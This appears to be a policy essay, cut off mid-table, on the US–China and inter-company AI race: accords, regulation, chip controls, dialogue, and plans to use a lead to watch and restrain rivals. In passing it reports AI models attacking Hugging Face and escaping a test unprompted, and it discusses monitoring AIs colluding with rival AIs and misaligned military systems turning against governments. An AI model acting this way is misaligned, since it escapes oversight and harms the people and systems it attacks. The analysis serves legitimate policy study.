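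On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that month that the Accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. Amodei says that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own. Anthropic had committed to its evaluators 17 days before the signing, so they are not evidence that the Accord works.

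Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies. Under the legislation he outlines, which remains a proposal, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, report serious incidents publicly, and accept embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

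A limit on capability also needs a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and combining it with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories, and that the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

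### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep others out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with such rules, so those companies will end up writing them. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off.

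Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens, and a law could exempt any company far from the frontier. But a newcomer would lose that exemption just as it began to catch up, when it might still have much less money than the leaders. Licensed testers and waiting periods would then cost it a larger share of its money than they cost the leaders.

The formal models suggest that a law could enrich the incumbents, as critics say, and still reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can earn more by pacing together than by racing, so a company might support pacing whether it cared about safety or only about money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer competitors can mean a safer race. The public would face higher prices and more concentrated power under such a law. OpenAI acknowledges this risk when it argues that competition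 gives users more choice and spreads power.

### Other reasons to spend on safety

Much of what OpenAI did was a response to incidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face also took over OpenAI's own computers, so the company had reason to act even if it cared about no one else. This fits Tsoy's finding that competing firms will make sacrifices to prevent accidents that hurt themselves. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether companies would make sacrifices to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed others.

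Anthropic's delay is a better test, because the company denies that an incident caused it. But part of the work will protect the new model's weights. That may make the world safer, but a company in a race would want to do it anyway for commercial reasons, since a thief who copied the weights could wipe out its lead at once.

Reputation also matters. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in a record share sale and begun trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Many things move a share price, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution, but they clearly did not punish this delay severely. Companies may also act early because they expect regulation. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy may help it meet some legal requirements, and a company that already has evaluators and waiting periods would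 spend less to comply with a law requiring them.

One could separate these causes from rivalry by comparing a company's safety work when its lead was long and when it was short. OpenAI led Epoch's index for about a year with GPT-4 and has since led it for much shorter periods, while its safety reviews reportedly became shorter. This fits the prediction that a close race lowers safety investment. But over the same years OpenAI began releasing models more often and automated more of its tests, and its spending on monitoring rose sharply after July 2026. Outsiders lack the yearly figures for each company's safety staff, compute and testing time that they would need to tell how much of the change rivalry caused.

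## What the United States and China have done

Congress would have to pass the law that Amodei wants, but the US government says it is in an AI race. In July 2025 the White House published a strategy called *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. President Trump refused to slow down in September 2026, when the heads of leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace. China's government says it does not want an AI arms race, but neither government's actions fully match what it says.

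### Speed at home and limits abroad

Much of the Action Plan would suit a country with a large technology industry and no rivals. It came with orders to build data centres faster and promote American technology exports. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, criticise the plan for mentioning China only twice and lacking a geopolitical perspective. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the means to keep up.

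Trump's own statements in 2026 sound more like a racer's. Axios reported in mid-September that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needs. Just after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him saying that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching.

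The Trump administration's record on chip exports is less consistent. Export controls require a licence to ship listed chips to certain countries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect. Washington later let Nvidia sell China its second-tier H200 chip under licence. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

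Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and said on the day of the announcement that one does not insult China just before visiting. He also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer ones have overtaken them. The policy of selling the H200 but restricting Blackwell looks like an attempt to keep China one generation behind while still earning money from it, with officials arguing over the details.

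The government has also restricted an American company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public entirely. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users, and that Trump had signed an order setting up a framework for companies to manage risks together with the government. So his administration is willing to make an American company lose sales to keep a capability from foreign users, but it has not required companies to delay a model until it is safe.

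### Superintelligence first or wide adoption

The best Chinese evidence on Beijing's aims comes from Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Lu points out that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes the American approach as "model-centric", with a few large companies trying to build ever more capable models. He says China treats AI as infrastructure. Its 2017 national plan covered technology, industry and governance together. Its policies from 2022 to 2025 promoted computing networks and practical uses, and a plan from January 2026 covers AI in manufacturing.

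A government could leave a secret project out of its published plans, and Lu himself writes of a Chinese "pathway toward AGI". But China also uses its published plans to direct local governments and companies, so they are more than publicity. Chinese developers' habit of releasing models openly also suggests that the state is not seeking sole possession of the strongest AI, since it would then have reason to keep the models secret. MacCarthy and Schonander explain the open releases as a way to embed Chinese models widely at home and abroad.

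China's spending is harder to interpret. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, by the estimate in the first section, but export controls prevent China from buying the best chips, so the gap doesn't show that it has chosen restraint. Its response to the H200 is better evidence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese orders had been few because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China expected the race to be over in two years, it would probably buy every H200 it could. Buying few makes more sense if it expects to compete for decades and fears depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

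Military AI is an exception. Qi Haotian, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues' collection, writes that neither country is willing to look weak here, and that each is likely to answer the other's deployments with more of its own. In an ordinary security dilemma, states arm only because they fear each other. Qi thinks this situation is worse because both countries also hope to change the military balance in their favour. He describes something closer to a race than Lu does, though a state can race for better drones and command systems without trying to build superintelligence.

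Overall, the public evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants wide adoption of AI and technological independence. It is weaker evidence of what China would do if it had enough chips to compete for first place.

### China's rules and its calls for global governance

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Developers must register and test many models, and China also has rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that these rules did not dramatically slow innovation. Regulators first designed them to control information online, so strict enforcement would not show that Beijing takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. China still has no comprehensive AI law, but it said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

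In July 2025, China proposed a Global AI Governance Action Plan and a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg regard this as a ploy. They reason that China is behind and would benefit from rules that slowed everyone down, especially if China secretly broke them.

The reaction to Amodei's and Altman's latest calls for a slower pace fits that theory only partly. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked strategy institute, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports both remarks, citing the South China Morning Post.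 If Beijing mainly wanted a general slowdown, one would expect its advisers to welcome one proposed by the leading companies' own chief executives. But Gao and Gong do not speak for the government, and they were defending China's own industry, so they might still be glad to see American companies slow down.

### How fear of falling behind affects regulation

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, thinks both countries are making themselves less safe. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. When every country acts on this belief, each one's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less secure.

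US Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That year, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters argued that the country would otherwise lose the race. The argument is influential, but the ban did not become law. Some of those who use the argument may want less regulation regardless of the race.

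Abiri says that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- a burst of speed produces a lasting lead
- regulation slows innovation a great deal
- the resulting lead makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers that the missing rules would have prevented.

He cites, against the first, a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months. As the first section explained, a small percentage gap can still represent months of work, so this comparison makes leads seem to vanish faster than they do. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in chips and the tools to make them has a half-life of five to ten years, though they disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this figure. If the figure is roughly right, hardware provides the more durable advantage,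 and looser safety rules do little to protect it.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he compares AI with cars, where environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. China's experience offers some support, but registering a chatbot is a much smaller burden than withholding a frontier model. The type of rule also matters. If a law delayed every American release by two months while research continued as before, the US lead in released models would shrink once, by two months. If a law instead made American research 20 percent slower, the lead would shrink by about 2.4 months every year, assuming Chinese progress did not slow too. A government that fears losing its lead has much more reason to resist the second law than the first.

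The third assumption is the most disputed. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to let small groups obtain biological weapons, and finally to produce AI that governments cannot control. His critics reply that losing the lead would itself be a disaster. Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. Dodge and Hochberg add that an adversary will turn AI into a weapon whatever the United States does, so only superior AI can protect the country.

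Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos to give defenders a head start in repairing their software. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The head start was possible because of an American lead, but it also depended on Anthropic not releasing the model to the public, and a company rushing to beat its competitors might not have waited. A lead can add to security, but some of that benefit is lost if companies have to give up caution to get it.

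The two sides are also partly discussing different policies. Abiri defends safety rules at home, while Dodge and Hochberg mostly oppose treaties and favour chip controls. A government could restrict exports to China and also regulate its own companies, as Amodei proposes.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with limited success. The American side sent technical experts, the Chinese side sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume government talks.

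On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that export controls were not up for negotiation. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and noted that it took place during trade consultations.

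The White House announced the results of the Washington summit on 25 September, and China gave its own account a day later. Both described an incident channel and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, but they used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in Caixin, calls it the China–US AI dialogue. Beijing described it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

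On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China did promise more cooperation on AI in its official summary, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but it was also threatening countermeasures against the new chip rules.

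There is no public confirmation that the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had set it for 27 November. It also said the agreed deadline was the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting in December. On 3 December, Free Press Journal said that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

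### What talks could achieve

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and the incident channel addresses this danger. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into Chinese computers, a quick and credible warning could prevent retaliation. Gong points out that for this to work, the two sides need to agree on what counts as an incident and which incidents they must report. Abiri argues in Caixin that such a channel helps only once something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before release.

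Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, has a wider aim, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two would share some methods, such as tests for whether a model can design a pathogen or evade human control. Some of these methods could also help a rival build stronger AI, so Sheehan would compare how much each one improves safety with how much it improves capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

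His second aim is for each side to learn how the other handles safety. He worries that without this information, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to go faster. Talks cannot prove that Chinese officials will keep a promise, but an expert can often tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This reassurance could help if the two countries face a coordination problem, but not if either would rush past a careful rival anyway.

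MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want the two countries to exchange methods without bargaining. They would start with a short list of technical risks and leave out export controls, access to American models and pressure on China to stop releasing open models. They consider proposals by Chris McGuire and Paul Triolo too ambitious for now. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo, an analyst, suggests agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

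Dodge and Hochberg reject any agreement that limits AI. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while China ignores it, and they consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. These objections are strongest against McGuire's idea and matter much less for safety in parallel, where neither country gives up anything in return for a promise. The remaining risk is that China learns something useful about building AI, which Sheehan's test is meant to limit.

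### Why actions alone do not reveal a race

Nobody can observe how fast either state would have moved without a rival. Most of what the two governments have done would also make sense as ordinary industrial policy:

| Action | As part of a race | As industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| US support for new data centres | Reach the strongest AI first | Attract investment and jobs |
| US sales of the H200 to China | Keep China dependent on older chips | Earn export revenue |
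| China's few H200 orders | Secure a supply that no rival can cut off | Protect domestic chipmakers |
| China's plan for AI in manufacturing | Build the economic base for a long contest | Raise productivity |

Even restrictions that hurt a country's own companies don't clearly show that its government is racing to build superintelligence. American chip controls reduced Nvidia's sales, which suggests a security motive, but a government might want to keep China's army from getting better weapons without caring who builds superintelligence first.

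Sacrifices that make sense only if speed is decisive would be better evidence of a race. For example, a state might take chips away from profitable uses and give them to a single secret project, or waive safety tests it had considered necessary. If a government relaxed its rules each time its lead shrank and restored them when the lead grew, rivalry would be a likely cause. The American record doesn't clearly show this pattern, since the November chip rules followed both a dispute inside the administration and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy.

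Officials in Washington and Beijing have to interpret the same ambiguous actions and may assume the worst. A Chinese planner who reads the American document *Winning the Race* as a plan for dominance could recommend a secret project, even if the document was written mostly with data centres and exports in mind.

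## The argument for using a lead to watch and restrain rivals

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is racing might try to find out, and to stop the rival's most dangerous projects. Some writers on AI think that powerful AI would make both possible, and that careful developers should therefore stay ahead.

The argument begins with a developer that is about to build a very powerful AI system and takes the danger seriously. If it rushes, its system may cause a disaster, but if it waits, a less careful developer may cause one. Even if it builds a safe system, the less careful developer is still at work. Careful developers therefore need to be able to contain careless ones, either by stopping them from using a dangerous system or by limiting the harm it does. Both tasks probably require AI about as strong as the systems to be contained, so careful developers cannot simply stay out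 of the race. Once they have a strong system they trust, they or their governments could use it to search the world for dangerous projects and even interfere with them.

### Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the Oxford race model, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could suppress its competitors. In his account, whether any project gains one depends on how fast AI improves compared with the gap between projects. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days, a project that is a month ahead could complete that step before any other project begins it. If the step takes decades, several projects will probably complete it at around the same time.

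In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should lead and use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other had time to respond. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and ultimately relied on American military power.

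In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny key supplies to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Amodei argues that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer and no longer competing. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes the main passage of this proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to argue against it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei adds that a coalition with the strongest AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

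Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear dictatorship as well as accidents, which makes their plans harder for China to accept. If the coalition worried only about accidents, China could satisfy it by proving that its systems were safe. But a dictator would want a safe and obedient AI, so proof of safety would not reassure someone who fears repression.

### Six premises

The full argument needs six things to be true:

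1. The lead is large and lasts long enough to use.
2. The leader can trust its own AI.
3. The leader can find its rivals' dangerous projects.
4. It can stop them at a tolerable cost.
5. Rivals do not act first.
6. The leader does not abuse its power.

If each of the six premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 26 percent. But the premises affect one another. A longer lead, for example, gives the leader more time to make its AI trustworthy but also makes abuse easier. A low figure would not refute the argument, since its supporters compare checking rivals with the risk of leaving careless ones alone. Parts of the plan could also work without the rest. A leader that only watches does not need to stop anyone, and early warning of a rival's progress could still be useful.

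### A time budget

A leader could use up its lead quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it needs four months of safety work before it can trust its strongest system, and then five months to build a monitoring system that runs on it. The leader makes no other progress during these nine months, while its rival continues at full speed.

| | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months of safety work | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
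| After 5 more months of building the monitoring system | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |

With a six-month lead, the rival catches up two months into the building work. A 12-month lead leaves the leader three months to find dangerous projects and act. Even that margin is thin, because Aschenbrenner suggests that safety alone might require a six-month delay at a critical moment, which would leave one month.

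If the leader did both jobs at once with separate teams, the monitoring system would run on an AI that the safety team was still testing. To finish within six months, the monitoring team would have to start after one month, when the AI had gone through only a quarter of its safety work. The two teams would also compete for chips and for the few people who understand the model. Spending six months on safety and then another six on checking rivals would require a 12-month lead, but the leader has only six months.

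The budget is less strict if the rival slows down when the leader does, which could happen if the rival had been copying the leader. At two-thirds of its former speed, the rival needs nine months to close a six-month gap, which is just enough. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The American lead over China of about seven months is two months too short for this example on the strict count. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible would be enough. The leads of a few weeks between American companies would be too short even for the safety work.

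### What a lead is worth

Measuring a lead in months may understate its value. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when by his account an American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

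If each year brought ten years of ordinary progress, a leader would need to be two to three years ahead to match the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's own example. A seven-month lead would be worth only about six years of ordinary progress, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of mere months could still be decisive if AI improves explosively. Kannegieter (2024) objects that Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI is imminent, perhaps arriving by 2027, depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

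Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says the top companies are now within a few months of each other. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, she explains, a lead that short could separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superior one.

But the gap in capability grows only while the leader keeps using its AI to build better AI. If the leader stops for four months of safety work, it gives up the fastest progress it has ever made, and its rival may start the same process in the meantime. So an intelligence explosion would make a lead more useful for checking rivals, but the leader would also give up more by spending any of that lead on safety.

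A lead can also shrink if rivals obtain the leader's technology. Aschenbrenner himself warned that poor security at American laboratories could let China steal their key algorithms or the finished model. Anthropic points to smuggling, citing a case in which prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Better security would therefore help under every version of the argument without provoking anyone.

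### Trusting the leader's own AI

Tegmark thinks the entente fails at this point. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. In his view, developers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He complains that most alignment work trains models to avoid harmful statements, which may only teach them to hide what they would do.

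The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this worry, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to carry it out. A leader that wanted to disrupt a rival by cyberattack would be ordering its AI to do something similar, and would have to trust it to attack only the intended target. Cotra warns that the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces will probably be trained in similar ways, and that if both are badly misaligned, they might work together against both governments. An AI that watches a rival's AI could also collude with it.

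Amodei replies that dangerous AI is not inevitable. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal. But he also says AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and he considers the risk real. The researchers' finding is a reason to think the leader might succeed in making its AI trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the leader will know when it has succeeded.

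The argument works best if making AI safe is difficult but possible, so that a careful developer can succeed with an effort that a careless one would skip. If it were easy, rivals would manage it too, and the leader would have little reason to stop them. If it were impossible, the leader could not trust its own system either.

How much trust the leader needs depends on how well checking works. Suppose that a rival's system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that checking would halve this to 15 percent. If the leader's AI has a chance *m* of causing a disaster while doing the checking, the total risk is

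1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − 0.15).

This is below 30 percent only if *m* is below about 18 percent. If checking removes only a fifth of the rival's risk, *m* has to be below about 8 percent. A leader that is bad at finding or stopping rivals therefore needs a more trustworthy AI to justify trying. These numbers are invented too, and a real leader would be tempted to underestimate its own *m*.

Some kinds of checking need less trust than others. Software that sorts satellite pictures of data centres could not take over anything, unlike an agent with the skill and permission to break into foreign computers. Tegmark favours what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps with specific goals. Much of the monitoring would fit this description. He wants the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards in their own interest, and then to pressure other countries together.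 So he accepts that powerful states may restrain weaker ones, but he objects to a race between the two most powerful.

### Finding and stopping a rival's project

A leader has to find a dangerous project before stopping it, so the plan would fail if a rival hid its chips and staff well enough. Supporters can reply that the leader needs to find only the projects large enough to be dangerous.

Stopping a rival's project may be harder than finding it, because the leader may have no measure that is strong enough to work without doing too much harm. Sanctions and export controls do the leader fairly little harm, but a large country with its own chip industry can endure them for years. An air strike on a data centre might stop a project, but it could start a war between nuclear powers.

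One reply is that delay may be all the leader needs. In the time budget above, slowing the rival by a third made a six-month lead last nine months. But the leader then has to use the extra time well, such as by doing safety work that it shares with the rival or negotiating an agreement. Otherwise it will face the same rival later, and that rival will probably be angrier and less dependent on foreign suppliers.

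Amodei's entente strategy would instead try to make the rival want to stop. A government might join the coalition without being attacked if joining brought medicines, growth and security, and competing brought isolation. But the rival would have to give up its own frontier AI before receiving most of the benefits, and would then have little power to punish the coalition for breaking its promises. To get China to accept, the coalition would probably have to hand over some of the benefits early or give China a lasting share of control.

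Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it leverage. Tegmark, by contrast, thinks that if the West follows the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race as well, and both sides will cut corners. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner says he is only describing. A rival that expected to fall permanently behind might even attack before the leader was ready.

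Aschenbrenner answers that China will make an all-out effort anyway once its leaders understand what is at stake, so American restraint would gain nothing. The record up to late 2026 gives this only limited support. China's plans and its few orders for H200 chips (see the previous section) suggest that it mainly wants wide adoption and independence from foreign suppliers. If so, the United States could still provoke a Chinese race for superintelligence, and the critics' warning deserves weight unless Beijing is already running a secret project.

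### Abuse of power

AI that can search the world's messages for a hidden AI project can also search them for critics of the government. Amodei warns that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read everything it found, and perhaps produce a complete list of people who disagree with a government. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI would remove this limit, and it would also weaken the safeguards in democracies, because a few officials could do what once required thousands of people to cooperate.

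Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. Current Affairs, an American magazine, accuses him of a simplistic view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. He is more careful than that, since he ranks democracies second among his worries. But his plan still gives the United States and its allies most of the power he fears others having, and relies on them to limit themselves. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also turn against it.

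Cotra is more concerned about the leading company. If AI research speeds up suddenly, one company's AI might become so strong that the police, the army and every other AI system together could not defend against it. People would then depend on that AI, which could be Claude, for protection against its own misuse or misbehavior. The company's chief executive could secretly train the model to obey him instead of the law. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

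She proposes two rules, with outsiders checking that companies follow them. One would require companies to sell every model they use internally. This would prevent a company from hoarding a powerful model, but rivals could buy the same model, so a leader that followed the rule could not keep a stronger AI for checking them.

Under the other rule, companies would train their models to obey the law, even against the company's wishes. This would leave the lead intact and make it harder for an executive to seize power. It would help less against a government, which can change the law. It is also unclear whether such a model should spy abroad when its own government asks, since the spying would usually be illegal in the rival project's country.

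Amodei wants firm limits within democracies. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a government against its own people as entirely illegitimate, and he wants control of any drone army to be shared among more than a handful of people. These limits would protect a country's own citizens better than they would protect foreigners. A government could respect all these limits and still label a commercial competitor's project dangerous in order to stop it.

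A neutral international agency could decide which projects are dangerous, so that the leader would not be judging its own competitors. Monitoring software could reveal only whether a project had crossed an agreed limit. Rivals would be more likely to accept such a system, which would shift the plan from watching them towards verifying that they kept to agreed limits. But the agency would also need access to the leader's projects, and a state that thought it was about to win might refuse.

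Keeping several companies level would stop any one of them from becoming too powerful, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety. A 12-month lead leaves time for both safety work and a monitoring system, but it is also more dangerous than a six-month lead if the leader turns out to be untrustworthy. Laws and inspectors would have to be in place before the lead became that large, because a leader that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could ignore them.

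### A company or a state in the lead

Who holds the lead affects nearly every premise, because companies and states have different powers.

| | Leading company | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Its own staff, models and customers | Every company on its territory, but none abroad |
| Law | Breaking into a rival's computers is a crime | Can pass laws for its own companies; sabotage abroad can amount to an act of war |
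| Means | The strongest models and the people who understand them | Spies, satellites, export controls, sanctions and armed forces |

A company can lawfully share its safety methods, tell the government what it learns about dangerous projects, and block customers who try to distil its models. It cannot inspect a competitor without permission, and agreeing with competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei says AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. These limits also protect the public from a company that decides on its own to police AI worldwide.

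A company's closest rival is usually another American company a few weeks behind. If Anthropic stopped for nine months to do safety work and build a monitoring system, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before any Chinese company did. A government could make all of them stop together, and then the lead over China would be the one that mattered. The country can therefore use that lead only if its companies cannot race each other in the meantime.

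Amodei's proposed law, which would let regulators block dangerous models, would partly achieve this. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that he was already calling for such a power in June 2026. It would let a state restrain companies at home by law, which is the easiest kind of checking, but it would not apply to a laboratory in China.

A state in turn depends on its companies, because they have the strongest AI. The US government has shown that it can give them orders: in June 2026 it made Anthropic restrict foreign access to its models. A partnership between a state and a company could combine the company's AI with the state's authority and resources, and would probably be the only leader able to do everything the argument requires. It would also be the most dangerous leader to trust, because the government would be relying on help from the company it ought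 to police.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has used a lead for defence without checking its rivals' systems. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave selected partners a head start in repairing their software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that the Firefox browser's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure how serious the bugs were. But Epoch AI's separate count of serious vulnerabilities, described in the first section, also rose sharply after Mythos appeared.

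Glasswing makes a rival's AI less dangerous by leaving it fewer software flaws to exploit. It did not gather information about rival laboratories or slow them down. Anthropic needed a lead of only a few months and an AI whose work programmers could review before using it. It did not have to find a hidden project or threaten anyone.

The benefit also lasts longer than the lead. A flaw fixed in Firefox in April stays fixed when a rival builds an equally strong model in November, whereas a monitoring system that relies on stronger AI becomes less useful as the rival catches up. New models will find new flaws, so defenders still gain from getting each model first.

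Repairing software cannot replace watching and restraining rivals, because it offers little protection against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and does not make a careless developer control its own system. Anthropic also decided, without any public authority, which organisations would receive its model and so be safer than others.

Not everyone saw the programme as harmless. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The same model can find flaws for a repair team or an attacker, and Chinese officials cannot reliably tell whether an American intelligence agency is also using it.

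## What can be detected of a rival's AI programme

A leader that wants to check its rival faces the same uncertainty as those Chinese officials. To judge whether the rival's programme is dangerous, an observer would need to know how many chips the rival has, where they are, whether it is using them to train a new model, what its best models can do, how careful its developers are and what their leaders intend. Satellite images and sales records are fairly good for locating chips. For almost everything else, the observer depends on informants, intercepted data or the rival's cooperation.

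| What the observer wants to know | Best means without consent | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
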